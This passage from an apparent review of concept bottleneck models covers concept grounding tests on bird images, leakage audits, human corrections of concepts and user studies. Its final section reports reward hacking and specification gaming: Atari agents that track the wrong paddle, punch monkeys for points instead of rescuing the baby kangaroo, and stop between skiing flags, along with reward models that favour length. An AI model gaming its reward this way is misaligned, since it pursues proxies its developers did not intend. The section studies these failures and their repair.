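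A later version of the test gave a very different ranking. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported pass rates of 56.2% for a sequential bottleneck, 53.1% for a joint one and 27.6% for Huang and colleagues' design. Yan and colleagues used a CLIP backbone, the original per-image labels and a different way of drawing the maps. They also appear to have used whole photographs, in which the bird is smaller and a 90-pixel box covers more of it. They note that the box accepts peaks that are only near the right part. A pass rate from this test therefore means little outside its own set-up.

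### Hiding part of the bird

Raman and colleagues used a test that doesn't need a map. They blacked out the area around either the body part a concept names or an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept's score changed. They ran the same test on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

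| Model | CUB: named part hidden | CUB: other part hidden | COCO: named object hidden | COCO: other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 11.3 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 9.5 |
| Concept embedding model | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

If a concept score is grounded in the body part it names, it should change a lot when that part is hidden and very little when another part is. On CUB, the two changes are almost equal. Hiding a bird's tail changes the "tail colour" score about as much as hiding its belly would.

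Raman and colleagues consider the two newer designs promising because they represent each concept in more detail. On simple artificial images, these designs' scores were somewhat harder to manipulate by altering irrelevant regions. On CUB, however, their scores changed by at most 3.5 points even when the named part was hidden. A score that never responded to anything would have zeros in every column. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the small changes as insensitivity to the concept's region, which seems right. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar deletion test for models built without human concept labels. According to Saralajew and colleagues, those models' scores kept 87–90% of their value.

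Class-level labels encourage this behaviour, since they give a tail colour even for photographs where the tail is out of view.

Raman and colleagues also prove that correlated concepts can make the named part unnecessary. Suppose a model knows s other concepts perfectly. Each has a value that settles whether the tail is black with probability at least 1 − α, and each such value occurs in at least a share β of images. Some predictor that ignores the tail then has an error of at most

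α + (1 − β)^s.

With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten such concepts, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. The proof assumes the ten values occur independently, which is doubtful for bird attributes. It also shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues begin their October 2026 audit by pointing out that common bottleneck models name the species correctly more than 70% of the time, but the best classifier given the workers' per-image answers did so only 37.5% of the time.

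The 37.5% is a reference point that a well-grounded model could beat. A network can detect finer detail than a yes-or-no answer records, and training on thousands of answers can average out individual workers' mistakes. The classifier also had at most about 30 training examples per species to learn what the answers imply.

A side result of the audit fits the point about averaging. On test photographs, an ordinary bottleneck trained on the per-image answers agreed with 80.0% of those answers and 84.1% of the class-level labels, which it had never been trained on. It may have learned to ignore the workers' mistakes or to recognise the species. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the audit tests where the extra information enters.

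First, a model's answer may not come from the concept scores it displays. The researchers froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from those scores. For a concept embedding model trained on class-level labels, the probe reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. A probe on the model's internal vectors reached 75.0%. With per-image labels, the gap between the score probe and the model was wider, at 52.2% against 67.5%.

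The ordinary bottleneck also had a 3.6-point gap with class-level labels. Its label predictor gets information about the image only through the concepts, so this gap presumably comes from fitting the probe separately. Saralajew and colleagues consider that explanation for part of the gap. Some of the concept embedding model's 7.2-point gap could have the same cause. Its 15.3-point gap with per-image labels is stronger evidence of a bypass, since the ordinary bottleneck's gap with those labels was only one point.

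### Shrinking the patch behind each score

A model can also encode species information in the scores themselves. In an ordinary network, every concept score can depend on the whole photograph. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the backbone with BagNet, a network that describes an image one small patch at a time. They compared each patch with a learned pattern for the concept and used the best match as the score. A score for "black wing" then depends on a single patch, and anyone can look up which one.

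The researchers trained these models on class-level concept labels alone, then froze them and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from the concept scores. They also trained one version jointly on concepts and species. The images were 224 pixels wide and centred on the bird.

| Area behind each score | Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet-50) | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
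| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Restricting each concept score to a 33-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, lowered species accuracy by 29 percentage points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores came from visual context beyond a local patch.

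The smaller patches also remove legitimate evidence. A nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing, and concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy. With the smallest patches, concept accuracy is 76.2%, which is worse than the score of about 80% from answering "absent" every time on these labels. The drop in species accuracy to 16% is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts. The drop between the whole image and 33-pixel patches is more informative because concept accuracy stayed at 90%, but some of it could also come from losing legitimate evidence about large features. The researchers caution that changing the backbone may alter more than patch size.

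Joint training had the opposite effect. With the patch size unchanged, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

The audit also found that giving each concept its own features, instead of making all concepts share one set, raised both accuracies. The researchers therefore consider separate features a requirement for this kind of model, not a drawback.

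The last choice concerns how a model computes a score from a list of features g and a list of concept weights w:

s = w · g = ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ.

The angle θ measures how well the features match the concept, while the lengths ‖w‖ and ‖g‖ only scale the result. In a standard bottleneck, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that the lengths carried species information. The species may also have been harder to learn because a cosine is limited to the narrow range between −1 and 1. Every model in the patch experiment used cosines, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

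### Heads that stand in for wings

At 43%, the 33-pixel model was close to the 37.5% reference. But the researchers could trace each of its scores to a patch, and many of the patches were in the wrong place, so being close to the reference doesn't show that the scores contain only what the concepts express.

The test checked whether the patch behind a concept's score lay within about 34 pixels of the body part that the concept names. It covered only concepts that the worker had marked as present with reasonable certainty, that the model also predicted, and whose body part was visible. The table gives the percentage of patches within that distance.

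| Named part | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. These labels give every image of a species the same concepts, so the model can predict tail colour from any patch that identifies the species, such as the distinctive head. Training doesn't penalise this. Using a small patch limits how much of the image can influence a score, but which patch the model learns to use depends on the labels.

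Per-image labels made the head a less reliable substitute, and the results for bodies and wings roughly doubled, though the improvement was still modest. A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are no better than random points would give. A stricter test used concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and measured how often the patch lay closer to the correct part. The rate was 57% with per-image labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

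### Labels that force the right choice

Despite the results on CUB, bottleneck models can learn to base concept scores mainly on the features they name. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary bottleneck models on computer-generated pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. The labels were always correct, and the cards appeared in many combinations. For most concepts, 70–80% of the positive evidence fell on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30–40%, roughly what an even spread over three cards would give.

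The researchers then gave each type of hand one fixed set of three cards, to imitate CUB's class-level labels. The two, three and four of hearts now always appeared together, so the model could not learn from the data which was which. Most concepts no longer responded to the right card. Concept accuracy was still 99.99%, slightly higher than in the versions with good grounding.

The results on real chest x-rays were weaker. Models trained on labels for each x-ray used different regions for different findings, but on average less than 40% of the positive evidence for any finding lay inside the areas radiologists outlined. When Furby and colleagues gave every x-ray in a class the same labels, the models used much the same region for every finding. They conclude that grounding needs accurate labels and varied combinations of concepts. CUB's usual labels satisfy neither condition well, and its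 200 species provide at most 200 combinations.

### Blurring the evidence

The audit's last test is similar to Raman and colleagues' masking. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept names and compared the fall in the concept's score with the fall after they blurred a random area or an unrelated part. They tested the 33-pixel model and a concept embedding model, both trained on class-level labels.

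In the concept embedding model, blurring the part a concept names lowered that concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, compared with 0.031 for blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user looking only at the concept scores would see almost no reason for the change.

The drop of 0.034 may be small partly because a probability close to 1 barely changes even when its logit falls a lot. The comparison between related and unrelated parts is less affected by this, and it shows that the named part has barely more effect than unrelated parts.

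Blurring the part a concept names lowered the 33-pixel model's scores by 0.437, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring an unrelated part lowered them by 0.284. The scores clearly respond to something local. But hiding the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while hiding other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135. This agrees with the finding that the head often supplies the evidence for concepts about other parts.

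The researchers didn't run the blurring test on an ordinary joint bottleneck, and they excluded that model from the patch test because its scores can't be traced to a patch. Most of the direct evidence about it therefore comes from the earlier work with maps and masks.

### Training on the right regions

If class-level labels don't determine which evidence a model uses, a developer can also train it on the concept's location. Yan and colleagues did this in November 2026 with a model that computes a map for each concept and averages it into a score. During training, they rewarded evidence inside the marked part and penalised evidence outside it. They also blurred parts of the image and rewarded the model when a concept's score fell more from blurring the named part than from blurring other parts.

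On CUB, this region training raised the pass rate in the 90-pixel test from 17.8% to 98.4%. Species accuracy was 86.2% without it and 85.9% with it, so two models can name birds almost equally well even when one locates its evidence far better. The pass rate was still about 85% when only about 200 training photographs had concept labels and part locations.

A well-placed map doesn't guarantee that a score depends on the marked part, because the features at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the image. When Yan and colleagues left out the blurring exercise, the pass rate hardly changed, at 98.2%, but across their six datasets the scores generally responded less when they removed the named part. The best-placed scores were also inaccurate, with an average precision of only 32% for the per-image concepts, so a score can come from the correct part of the image, such as the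 wing, and still be wrong about its colour.

### How to read a result on CUB

The audit makes a high concept score on this benchmark weaker evidence that a model perceives feathers and beaks accurately. An ordinary bottleneck had a concept accuracy of 95% under class-level labels, but 81% when Saralajew and colleagues checked it against what workers had reported for each photograph.

Small gains in species accuracy are just as ambiguous, because a new design might detect wings better or its scores might carry more information from the head or the background. Saralajew and colleagues recommend publishing the accuracy figure with a probe on the frozen concept scores, a probe on any hidden concept representations, the accuracy that the labels alone support, and a localisation or blurring test where possible. They don't propose discarding every gain that the labels can't explain, since some of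 it may come from real detail in the photograph.

The audit covers one dataset, and its localisation test leaves out concepts that a model wrongly predicts as present. Its results don't directly apply to the knee x-rays, where radiologists labelled each image and knees with the same grade can have different findings. Those conditions should help concept scores respond to the features they name, but the chest x-ray results suggest that labels for each image aren't always enough.

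## What happens when people correct the concepts?

A user can correct the score for "black tail" without knowing whether the model based it on the tail or the head, because the correction overwrites the score. Whether the model's final prediction then improves depends on how the label predictor uses the new score. In most experiments, the corrections come from the dataset's labels instead of a user, and Koh and colleagues call this source of perfect corrections an oracle.

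### Two readings of a knee

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced the ten concept scores one at a time with the radiologists' readings, in the same order for every x-ray. To choose the order, they corrected each concept alone on validation data and ranked the concepts by how much this improved the predicted grade. Replacing two concepts reduced the models' error (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 3. This is a far larger gain than switching from the black box to the best bottleneck model, which had reduced the error by only 0.023.

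The independent model had slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models before correction, but the lowest error once all ten concept values were correct, because its label predictor had been trained on true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse with correction.

Koh and colleagues also replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one. Without corrections, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less. The researchers found this surprising and could not explain it. Perhaps the grade depends on combinations of findings, which a weighted sum can only approximate. Errors in the concept scores may hide this weakness until someone corrects them.

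Most of these readings came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They add that only careful studies with people could establish this. The radiologists in the dataset never saw the model's scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have noticed the wrong ones.

### Asking for the colour of a wing

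For the bird task, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of related concepts, as if a person had answered "What colour is the wing?" They corrected the groups in random order because they had used the validation photographs to train the final models and had none left for choosing an order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Many of the questions were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

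Independent training again gave the largest gains. Koh and colleagues suspected that the makeshift percentile rule for correcting logits reduced the other models' gains, and corrections did work better on the joint model that used probabilities instead of logits.

The oracle's answers on CUB come from the class-level labels, which makes the results hard to apply to real users. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error on CUB fell to zero, but an oracle that supplies all 112 of a species' concept values has in effect identified the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs with expert concept labels, about 29% of the model's predictions were still wrong after every concept was corrected.

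Hidden body parts cause a further problem. Koh and colleagues set a part's concepts to 0, meaning "absent", if it was out of sight (described in their appendix). Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern still has black wings in the class-level labels when its wings are out of view, so setting that concept to 0 contradicts the labels that the label predictor relies on.

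An accurate correction can also lead the model to a wrong prediction. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for these few, a correction helped only if it changed the underparts to black, which is false for the photograph. They point out that this could be unfair to people. If most physicians in a dataset are white, a model trained on majority labels might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only after someone had entered the wrong race.

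### Choosing what to ask

Nobody will check 112 concepts for every photograph, so the order of the questions matters. Chauhan and colleagues developed a rule that picks a new question for each image after every answer. It gives each remaining concept the score

score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, which is highest when that probability is 0.5. Influence is how much the probability of the currently predicted answer would change, on average, if the user supplied the concept's value. Asking about a concept is of little use if its predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1, or if every likely reply leads to the same answer. The researchers tuned the three weights on validation data and left the bottleneck model unchanged.

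They tested the rule on birds, knee x-rays and chest x-rays. It beat a fixed order on all three, and the fixed order beat a random one. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper's abstract reports 5–10% after five questions, while its results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order.

The cost term matters when some questions need an expert. For the chest x-rays, Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists and set the cost of labelling a finding at 1 if it was very easy, 3 if moderately difficult and 10 if very difficult. Accounting for these costs improved accuracy for the same total cost.

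Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which concept to ask a person about next, including a simple one that picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, this rule halved the error after 12 corrections, while random order took 43. When each question covered a whole group of concepts, the rule needed 7 of the 28 groups, and random order needed 11. Correcting by group uses more concept values, because values in the same group partly repeat each other. But seven group questions may take less effort than twelve single ones, because a person can settle a whole group with one look at a bird's wing.

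It also helped to share a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images got more. Correcting the largest errors first worked best, but this requires knowing the true values in advance.

The questions that help the model most may be the ones a person can't answer. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the questions in the fixed order are about bill shape and wing colour, which are reasonably clear in the photograph. The questions chosen by their own rule are about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are folded. The oracle's answers come from the species' labels, but a user looking at the same photograph doesn't know them. The rule would suit someone with another source of information, such as a birdwatcher who saw the bird fly or a doctor who can examine the patient. Chauhan and colleagues ran no experiments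 with people.

### Letting one answer update other concepts

In an ordinary bottleneck model, when a person confirms that a bird has a black crown, the score for "black throat" doesn't change, although the two often occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in November 2026, describes a model that learns typical combinations of concepts, called profiles. For each image, it estimates how likely each profile is and how likely each concept is under that profile.

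Suppose there are two profiles, "all black" and "mostly pale", and the image makes them equally likely. Under the first, a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9. Under the second, each has a probability of 0.1. The model therefore starts with a probability of 0.5 for a black throat. If the user confirms a black crown, Bayes' rule multiplies each profile's weight by the probability it gave to that answer:

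new weight of "all black" = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, without a question about the throat.

Five corrections on CUB, starting with the most uncertain concepts, raised this model's accuracy in naming birds from 72.4% to 96.9%. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 87.5% for a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which also learns how concepts vary together, and from 67.3% to 76.8% for an ordinary hard bottleneck.

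This kind of inference works unusually well with class-level labels, because answers that narrow down the species also determine most of the remaining concepts. The same paper also uses CIFAR-10, where CLIP supplied the concept labels for each image and concepts vary within a class. The table shows the stochastic model's accuracy in percent after five corrections, chosen in three ways. The "most informative" concept is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about the final answer.

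| Concepts corrected | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 70.9 |
| Five at random | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Five most uncertain | 87.9 | 71.4 |
| Five most informative | 84.4 | 78.7 |

No single rule was best on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 five random corrections lowered accuracy. The paper attributes such losses to how the stochastic model updates its scores, moving the corrected concept to one chosen value and shifting the others along with it, sometimes in the wrong direction. The latent-class model's accuracy rose steadily on CIFAR-10.

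The paper also simulates user mistakes by reversing a share of the answers at random. The next table gives accuracy on CUB in percent, averaged over the range from no corrections to all 112.

| Wrong answers | Hard bottleneck | Stochastic model | Latent-class model | Latent-class model that expects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 | – |
| 10% | 92.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
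| 20% | 83.0 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 93.7 |

When one answer in five is wrong, the three models that treat the user's answers as correct perform about equally. The version in the last column is given the error rate and weighs each answer against the others, so an answer that fits none of the likely profiles has little effect. The bottom row is probably closest to how CUB's users would answer, since the workers who labelled the photographs disagreed with the class-level labels about 18% of the time. Their disagreements weren't random, though, and a developer wouldn't know the error rate in advance.

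### When a true value makes the answer worse

A correction can make a prediction worse even if the user is right. Suppose a model adds a spur score to a narrowing score. The true spur score is 2 and the true narrowing score is 1, but the model predicts 1 and 2, so the errors cancel and the total of 3 is correct. A user who corrects only the spur score raises the total to 4. Correcting the narrowing score as well brings it back to 3.

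A side channel makes such cases more likely. For example, a shadow on certain x-rays might lead the concept predictor to overstate narrowing by one grade, and the side channel might learn to subtract one whenever it detects the shadow. The two errors cancel. If a radiologist corrects the narrowing, the side channel still subtracts one, so the answer is now too low.

Verghese and colleagues measured the harm from correcting a set of concepts as the resulting rise in average task loss. Their models were hybrids, with a side channel that stays fixed during corrections. On CUB, they trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.020 on average. After the models were trained for the fully corrected case, correcting all 50 lowered the loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the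 loss still rose above its starting point at some stage.

Adding a penalty for every step that raised the loss reduced that share to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The percentages make the problem look larger than it is, because even a slight rise counts. The largest rise in loss across the steps averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of the information needed for the task, which is also when developers have most reason to add a side channel.

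Verghese and colleagues also prove that the two conditions proposed for benign leakage don't rule out harmful corrections. A model can meet one condition exactly and the other as closely as desired, and a correction can still raise its loss by any amount. The conditions describe where information is stored, but not how the label predictor reacts when someone changes only one part of its input.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that some models can't make full use of corrections on images unlike those they were trained on. Corrections should be especially valuable on such images, because a doctor may be able to read a noisy x-ray that confuses the model. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers, which it still computes from the image after someone corrects the concept. If the image is noisy, the list may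 be unlike any that the label predictor received in training. Even after the researchers had corrected every concept, the model was significantly less accurate on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones.

An ordinary bottleneck model avoids this weakness because a correction sets a concept to the same fixed value whatever the image looks like. Once every concept is correct, the label predictor receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In the experiment, the model's accuracy on noisy and clean images converged. But it can't make up for missing concepts.

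Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise that represents each concept by a fixed list of numbers plus an adjustment computed from the image:

representation = fixed part + (1 − H) × adjustment.

H is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability, measured in bits. At a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and the adjustment disappears. At 0.99, H is about 0.08 and 92% of the adjustment remains. The method relies on the model becoming less certain about unfamiliar images. Its concept predictions were less certain on the noisy photographs, but the harmful adjustment would remain if the model were confidently wrong about an image.

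### Two studies with real users

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested bottleneck models with 705 people in two online studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected people to be familiar with emails but to disagree about concepts such as "time pressure", and to be unfamiliar with the sparrows but to see concepts such as "striped chest" easily.

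Each model used six concepts and independent training. Before giving their own answer, participants either had no help, saw only the model's label, saw the label and the six concepts, or saw both and could switch concepts on and off to see whether the label changed. Everyone judged ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on eight. For the sparrows, the researchers used only photographs that showed all six features and checked the concept labels by hand.

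The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 | 85 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 | 89 |

On the emails, people did better with any kind of support than with none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, and they did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the label. Accepting every label from the model would have given a score of 80%, about three points below the best groups.

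Concepts could be most valuable when the model is wrong, because they give people a reason to doubt it. On emails the model misjudged, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. The difference was only just significant, and each person saw just two such emails.

The sparrow study doesn't repeat this result. When the model was wrong, people who could change concepts were right 60% of the time. The table implies roughly 50% for people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them, 55% for those who saw only the label, and almost 70% for those who had no help. Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences among the groups on these photographs. But the figures don't suggest that seeing the concepts helped people avoid the model's mistakes, and the model's help may have made some people more likely to follow a wrong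 label.

### How people used the corrections

More than a third of the people who could change concepts never did so, 36% with the emails and 35% with the sparrows. Across everyone in this condition, participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones for the emails, and 33% and 5% for the sparrows.

Because most concept values are already right, these rates can produce many bad edits. If one of an email's six values is wrong, people would change it 22% of the time and make an average of 0.45 changes to the five correct values. Only about a third of their changes would fix an error, compared with 57% at the sparrow rates. Some of the apparent mistakes on emails may have been reasonable, since language models produced that dataset's concept labels. When two of the researchers labelled the study's items themselves,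 they agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the sparrow concepts.

Changing a concept made no clear difference to accuracy on the emails, which was 82% when people had changed something and 83% when they hadn't. On the sparrows, accuracy was 88% when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't. Leaving out the people who never changed a concept raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%.

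These comparisons aren't randomised, because people chose whether to use the feature, and those who did may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant made no such difference in the email study. That makes self-selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since looking carefully may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

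The researchers also excluded 38% of the original participants in the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed had been in the group without help, so the researchers assigned later recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers. The results did not change when they analysed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random.

Being able to change concepts made people somewhat more confident about sparrows than people without help, but not about emails. It didn't raise trust in the model. In both studies, people who had changed concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. This may be sensible, as they had looked more closely at a model that was wrong on one item in five.

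### Perfect answers and human ones

The simulations assume that someone answers every question, always gives the value in the dataset and accepts the model's new answer. Bogani and colleagues' participants didn't correct at least two thirds of the wrong values, changed some that were right, and could ignore the model. The improvement from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the knee x-rays therefore estimates how much two correct readings improve the model's predictions, but doesn't predict how much a radiologist would improve by using the model.

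Correcting every concept would have improved the email model only slightly. It classified 92.3% of the 1,000 test emails correctly from its own concept scores, and about 93% from the dataset's concept labels. Most of its errors came from the step that predicts the answer from the concepts, which corrections don't change. A developer can make this comparison before building an interface for corrections, because it needs only labelled test data.

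The studies also didn't test the methods that did best in simulation. Participants chose which concepts to change, so the results don't show whether people would do better if they were directed to the concept with the most uncertain prediction. Changing one concept also didn't update the others. Both methods would matter less with the six concepts on the screen than they do with 112.

There is even less evidence about experts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby and colleagues let some participants change concept values in a game of blackjack. Bogani and colleagues report some sign that this helped when the model was not very accurate, but each group had only 13 people, and they had to set yes-or-no concepts with a sliding scale. Furby and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people often agreed with a model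 whether or not it was right.

Their second study is closer to Koh and colleagues' radiologist example because its participants had expertise in dermatology and classified realistic images. But no group worked without the model, and none saw only the model's label, so the study can't separate the benefit of correcting concepts from that of having the model's answer.

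## How have labelled concepts been used to align AI systems?

Aligning an AI system means making it act on the considerations that its developers and users intend. For instance, a chatbot's developers might want it to choose answers based on whether they are true, not how long they are. A black-box model has no designated part that represents these considerations, so developers mostly infer them from its behaviour. A layer of labelled concepts could show which considerations led to a decision and let someone change them.

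Researchers have tried using labelled concepts for alignment in reward models, game-playing agents and language models. Most of the labels came from other AI models rather than from people who examined each example, as radiologists did for the knee x-rays.

### Reward models that score named qualities

Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then scores new ones. The chatbot learns to give answers that score highly. An ordinary reward model outputs only a single number, so if those people tended to favour long answers, the model may reward length without anyone noticing.

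Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compute the reward from ten named scores instead. These are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁(x) · c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) · c₁₀(x, y).

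Each c is a concept score and each w is the weight the model gives that concept for this prompt, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The predicted probability that y is preferred to another answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic function.

Suppose only correctness and verbosity count, with weights of 1 and 0.6. A short, accurate answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for verbosity, which gives a reward of 1.12. A long answer with mistakes scores 0.6 and 1.0, which gives 1.20. The model therefore assigns the worse answer a 52% probability of being preferred. A developer who sees the two terms can set the weight on verbosity to zero, which raises the short answer's probability to 60%.

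The data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which of two answers was better on each of the ten qualities. This comparison is ambiguous for some qualities, because "better on verbosity" could mean longer or more concise.

Laguna and colleagues then computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten judgements. The ten concepts therefore fully determine the labels, so the experiment can't show whether ten qualities are enough to explain what people prefer. The researchers also didn't compare their model with an ordinary reward model, so it is unknown how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

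They studied which labels to buy. Judging every pair of answers on every quality would take about 3.8 million judgements, so they let the model request labels in batches. The best rule estimated how much each label would teach the model:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is entropy and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. If one version gives a probability of 0.9 that the first answer is more truthful and another gives 0.1, the label is worth about 0.53 bits, because it will show which version is closer to the truth. If both give 0.5, the label is worth nothing by this measure. The rule raised concept accuracy fastest, while preference accuracy stayed about the same whichever labels the model requested. Picking the concepts with the most variable scores made no clear difference. Uncertainty had been a good guide to which bird concepts to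 correct, but a score can also be uncertain because two answers are equally good, and a label then teaches the model little.

The design has no side channel, so the answer affects the reward only through the ten scores. But those scores are continuous and were trained jointly with the preference, so they can leak information beyond the labelled concepts. A developer can read the weights the network assigns for a prompt, but not why it assigns them. Laguna and colleagues also did not train a chatbot with the reward model. It is a plausible guess that removing the weight on verbosity would make a chatbot less wordy, but their experiment doesn't test this.

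ArmoRM, an earlier reward model by Wang and colleagues (2024), also scores several named objectives and uses a second network to weight them. Laguna and colleagues object that some of its concepts repeat each other, that the labels for different concepts came from different datasets, and that nobody had evaluated the individual concept scores. The lack of evaluation matters most for alignment, because a developer who edits the weight on "honesty" needs to know that the score measures honesty.

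### An agent that followed the wrong paddle

Agents that learn by trial and error can find a strategy that earns points in training for the wrong reason. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) looked for such strategies in Atari video games. Their agents have two bottlenecks. The first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies functions that the researchers wrote in advance, such as distance and speed, to that list to produce relations like "vertical distance between player and ball". A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree that a person can read. In a skiing game, the tree steers right when the skier's signed horizontal distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

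A program read the objects from the game's memory, without anyone labelling images. The first concepts were therefore almost perfectly accurate, and the experiments mainly test the steps that follow. To imitate a real detector, the researchers hid 5% of objects and added errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents that kept the small network instead of the tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo.

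In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the decision tree relied on the distance between the agent's paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle is a steadier signal.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the concept agents and ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels, fell to the level of random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the deep agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, so the researchers could not have predicted this failure from the maps. Anyone could have run this test on a black box, but the researchers had a reason to try it because of what they saw in the tree.

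To repair the agent, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects. The new agent played well with or without a visible opponent, and scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. The original agent's fault was using the position of the opponent's paddle, even though that position was accurate, so this repair differs from correcting the concepts a model predicts from a knee x-ray.

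In the game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to do that instead. The researchers used the named positions to write an extra reward for progress towards the baby, and the agents then completed the level. Named concepts therefore also give people a vocabulary for stating a goal.

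Specifying the reward correctly is still hard. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it to ski down the slope.

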